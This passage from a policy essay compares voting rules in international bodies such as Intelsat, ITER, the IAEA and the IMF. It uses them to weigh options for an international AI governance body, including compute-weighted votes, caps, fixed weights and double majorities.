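| IAEA, nuclear inspections | One state, one vote | It can't gain votes | Two-thirds majority for the budget |
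| International Seabed Authority | One state, one vote | Become a large enough investor or consumer to enter a special chamber | Every chamber can block major decisions |

#### Intelsat and ITER

The United States could have built a satellite system alone in 1964, but it wanted the diplomatic benefits of an international one. Intelsat's first rules guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 percent of the votes. If members were not unanimous on an important question, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some decisions, this requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days so that the Europeans couldn't block them indefinitely. In 1973, permanent rules that included the 40 percent cap replaced these temporary ones.

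Votes based on use gave members a reason to send more traffic through the shared system. Compute-weighted voting would instead reward states for chips they keep for themselves. If an AI body wanted to reward spending, it could give votes for contributions to shared inspectors or a shared research cluster, so that competition for votes would at least pay for something useful to everyone.

ITER, the international fusion project, ties its members' votes to fixed shares of the cost. The European Union provides 45.6 percent of the contributions and has the same share of the votes. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States each have about 9.1 percent. A rich member can't gain votes just by offering to contribute more, because any change to the cost shares needs unanimous consent.

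#### The IAEA and the Seabed Authority

Powerful states accept an equal vote in the IAEA partly, it seems, because the agency has limited power over them. It relies on the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto, to act on the violations it reports. The agency also reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for states with advanced nuclear technology. An AI agency could similarly give every member one vote in its assembly and reserve some board seats for states with large AI industries.

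The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, gives special representation to states with a large stake in its work. Its council has four chambers: four of the largest consumers of the relevant minerals, four of the largest investors in seabed mining, four exporters and 24 developing countries. A major decision needs two-thirds of the council, and a majority of any chamber can block it.

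Forethought reports that the United States wanted weighted voting, not just blocking rights, and stayed out when it didn't get it. This suggests that blocking rights don't always satisfy a powerful state, though one failed negotiation can't show that weighted votes would have been enough.

Reserving seats for the largest investors also creates competition, but only near the cut-off. The fifth-largest investor has a strong reason to overtake the fourth, while the largest gains nothing by investing more. Reserving seats for the largest holders of compute would have the same effect.

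### Attracting the strong and protecting the weak

Weighted voting helps attract powerful states, but it also makes it easier for them to impose rules on everyone else. According to Forethought, states tend to comply less with bodies that use weighted votes, perhaps because those that had little influence over a decision feel less bound by it. Requiring unanimity protects every member and improves compliance, but slows decisions.

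About a fifth of post-war international organisations used weighted voting, mostly development banks and bodies that managed trade in a commodity. The commodity bodies are probably the closest precedent for compute-weighted votes, because they based votes on exports and imports. They often required separate majorities among exporters and importers, so a large producer alone couldn't set terms for its customers. An AI body could require separate majorities among states that supply chips and states that depend on them.

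Forethought thinks weighted voting could work among Western allies, but acknowledges that states may accept it only in lending institutions, or where members contribute a lot of money. In a development bank, the largest contributors risk their own money. In a body that regulates AI, the states with the most compute could be imposing risks on everyone else, which is a good reason to consult them but a weaker reason to give them most of the votes.

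### Why Forethought would fix the weights

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes the most direct argument for fixed votes in an international AI project. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. If progress becomes very rapid after AGI is built, the first project to build it might gain so much power that it effectively became a world government, and its voting rules would then matter enormously.

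In that case Forethought favours weighted votes over one vote per country. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States, and the United States would be less likely to join. But Forethought doesn't want the weights to change as populations change. After AGI, a country might be able to expand its population very quickly, with digital citizens or with artificial wombs and robots that raise children. If each person had one vote, the country that grew fastest could seize control.

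Forethought holds these views weakly and presents the note as work in progress. It also recognises that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate as populations change.

Votes based on compute are not part of the argument, but it seems to apply to them. A member could also enlarge its compute to take control, and could do so with existing technology. Suppose a body requires 85 percent of the votes for major decisions, as the IMF does, and one member has 10 percent of the compute. That member could gain a veto by increasing its compute by about 59 percent if the others' compute stayed the same. If the others' compute grew 2.6-fold in the same year, the member would need a little more than a fourfold increase.

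Another weakness of weighting votes by compute rather than population is that a member's influence would depend partly on a rival's trade policy. The United States could reduce other countries' future votes by refusing export licences for chips.

#### A proposal based on Intelsat

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns these ideas into a detailed plan. Countries would vote according to their share of equity in the project. The United States would have 52 percent, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but companies wouldn't get votes.

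The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders. Everyone else together would have only 48 percent of the votes, so they couldn't make a major decision without the United States.

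Buying a vote in this system would fund the common project, and members would agree to stop training frontier models elsewhere. A body that gave votes for chips held by countries or companies would have neither feature. The plan still strongly favours the United States. Forethought accepts that it is unfair to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put any international limits on American control.

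### Options for an AI body

Suppose an AI body has 12 members. One has 75 percent of the members' total compute, another has 15 percent, and the other ten have 1 percent each. The table shows how different rules would divide the votes and what members would gain by building more compute. Gains are in percentage points, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Rule | Largest member's votes | Second member's votes | Ten small members' votes | Largest member's gain from 10 percent more compute | Small member's gain from doubling its compute |
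|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to compute | 75 | 15 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| The same, with a 40 percent cap on any member | 40 | 36 | 24 | 0 | 2.2 |
| IMF compression (exponent 0.95) | 72 | 16 | 12 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Square roots | 38 | 17 | 44 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| A quarter by compute, the rest equally | 25 | 10 | 65 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Fixed weights | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed | 0 | 0 |

#### Fixed weights

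Only fixed weights remove the incentive completely. A large holder of compute might welcome them if they reflected its current lead, since rivals couldn't later gain a majority by building more compute. A country that expected to catch up would be more reluctant, as Japan was in the 1930s. Members could reduce that reluctance by basing the weights on something other than compute from the start, so that the ranking less closely reflected who was ahead in AI.

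#### Caps and compression

A cap on votes stops the largest member from gaining anything by building more compute, but it gives every other member a stronger incentive to build. The votes the largest member loses go to the others in proportion to their compute, so each extra chip brings a small member more votes than it would without the cap. Allocating votes by the square root of compute reduces spending when states are equal, but here, with one member far ahead, it also makes building more rewarding for the small members.

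Square-root weighting also rewards splitting up compute. In the example, ten small members together hold a tenth of the compute and have 44 percent of the votes, while a single state with that tenth would have 20 percent. A large state could therefore gain by placing chips in friendly small countries, especially if the body counted chips by location.

The largest member would dislike either rule, since it would lose its majority. It might still join if important decisions needed a two-thirds majority, because 38 or 40 percent of the votes would be enough to block them.

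#### Several criteria

Combining compute with other measures weakens the incentive to build more compute, as in the contest model. The other measures should be hard to inflate or worth increasing for their own sake. Population, GDP and contributions to the body's budget would all do reasonably well.

A mixed formula needn't drive away the United States, which has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, a quarter of world GDP and 4 percent of the world's people. If each measure counted for a third, the United States would have about 35 percent of the votes, just enough to block a two-thirds majority. But every added measure gives members something else to negotiate, and the IMF's blended figure for GDP shows how detailed that negotiation can become.

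#### Double majorities

In a double majority, a proposal has to win two counts. The Council of the European Union usually needs the support of 55 percent of its member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, to pass a proposal. Blocking one takes at least four members, so the three largest can't do it by themselves.

An AI body could require proposals to win both a majority of its members and a majority of votes weighted by compute. The member with 75 percent of the compute could then block any proposal but couldn't pass one without the support of at least six others. Neither it nor the small members would gain voting power by adding chips, because it would still decide the compute-weighted vote alone. This looks like a good compromise while one state is far ahead. But if the leader's share fell close to 50 percent, it would have a strong reason to build more compute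 to keep its veto, and its rivals would have a strong reason to do the same to remove it.

Fixed vetoes, like those in MIRI's draft treaty, would avoid that problem and suit the states that held them, but vetoes have often deadlocked the Security Council.

#### Scheduled review

Fixed weights eventually become outdated, so members may want to set a date to review them. The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical changes. Forethought's proposed project would replace its temporary rules within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 at the latest.

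However, a review that rewarded current compute would restart the rush to build. If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, it would increase almost 120-fold in five years, so nearly all the chips in the new count would have been bought since the previous one. A review could avoid this by considering contributions and compliance instead, or by applying a rule that members had agreed at the start and that excluded compute.

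Members also need to decide what happens if the review fails. If the old weights continue, as they do in the IMF, those who benefit from them have little reason to compromise. If the agreement expires instead, they have more reason to compromise, and a large holder of compute may join more readily because its commitment is temporary. But expiry also makes it easy for a dissatisfied member to leave, and some members would start building more compute early in case the agreement ended.
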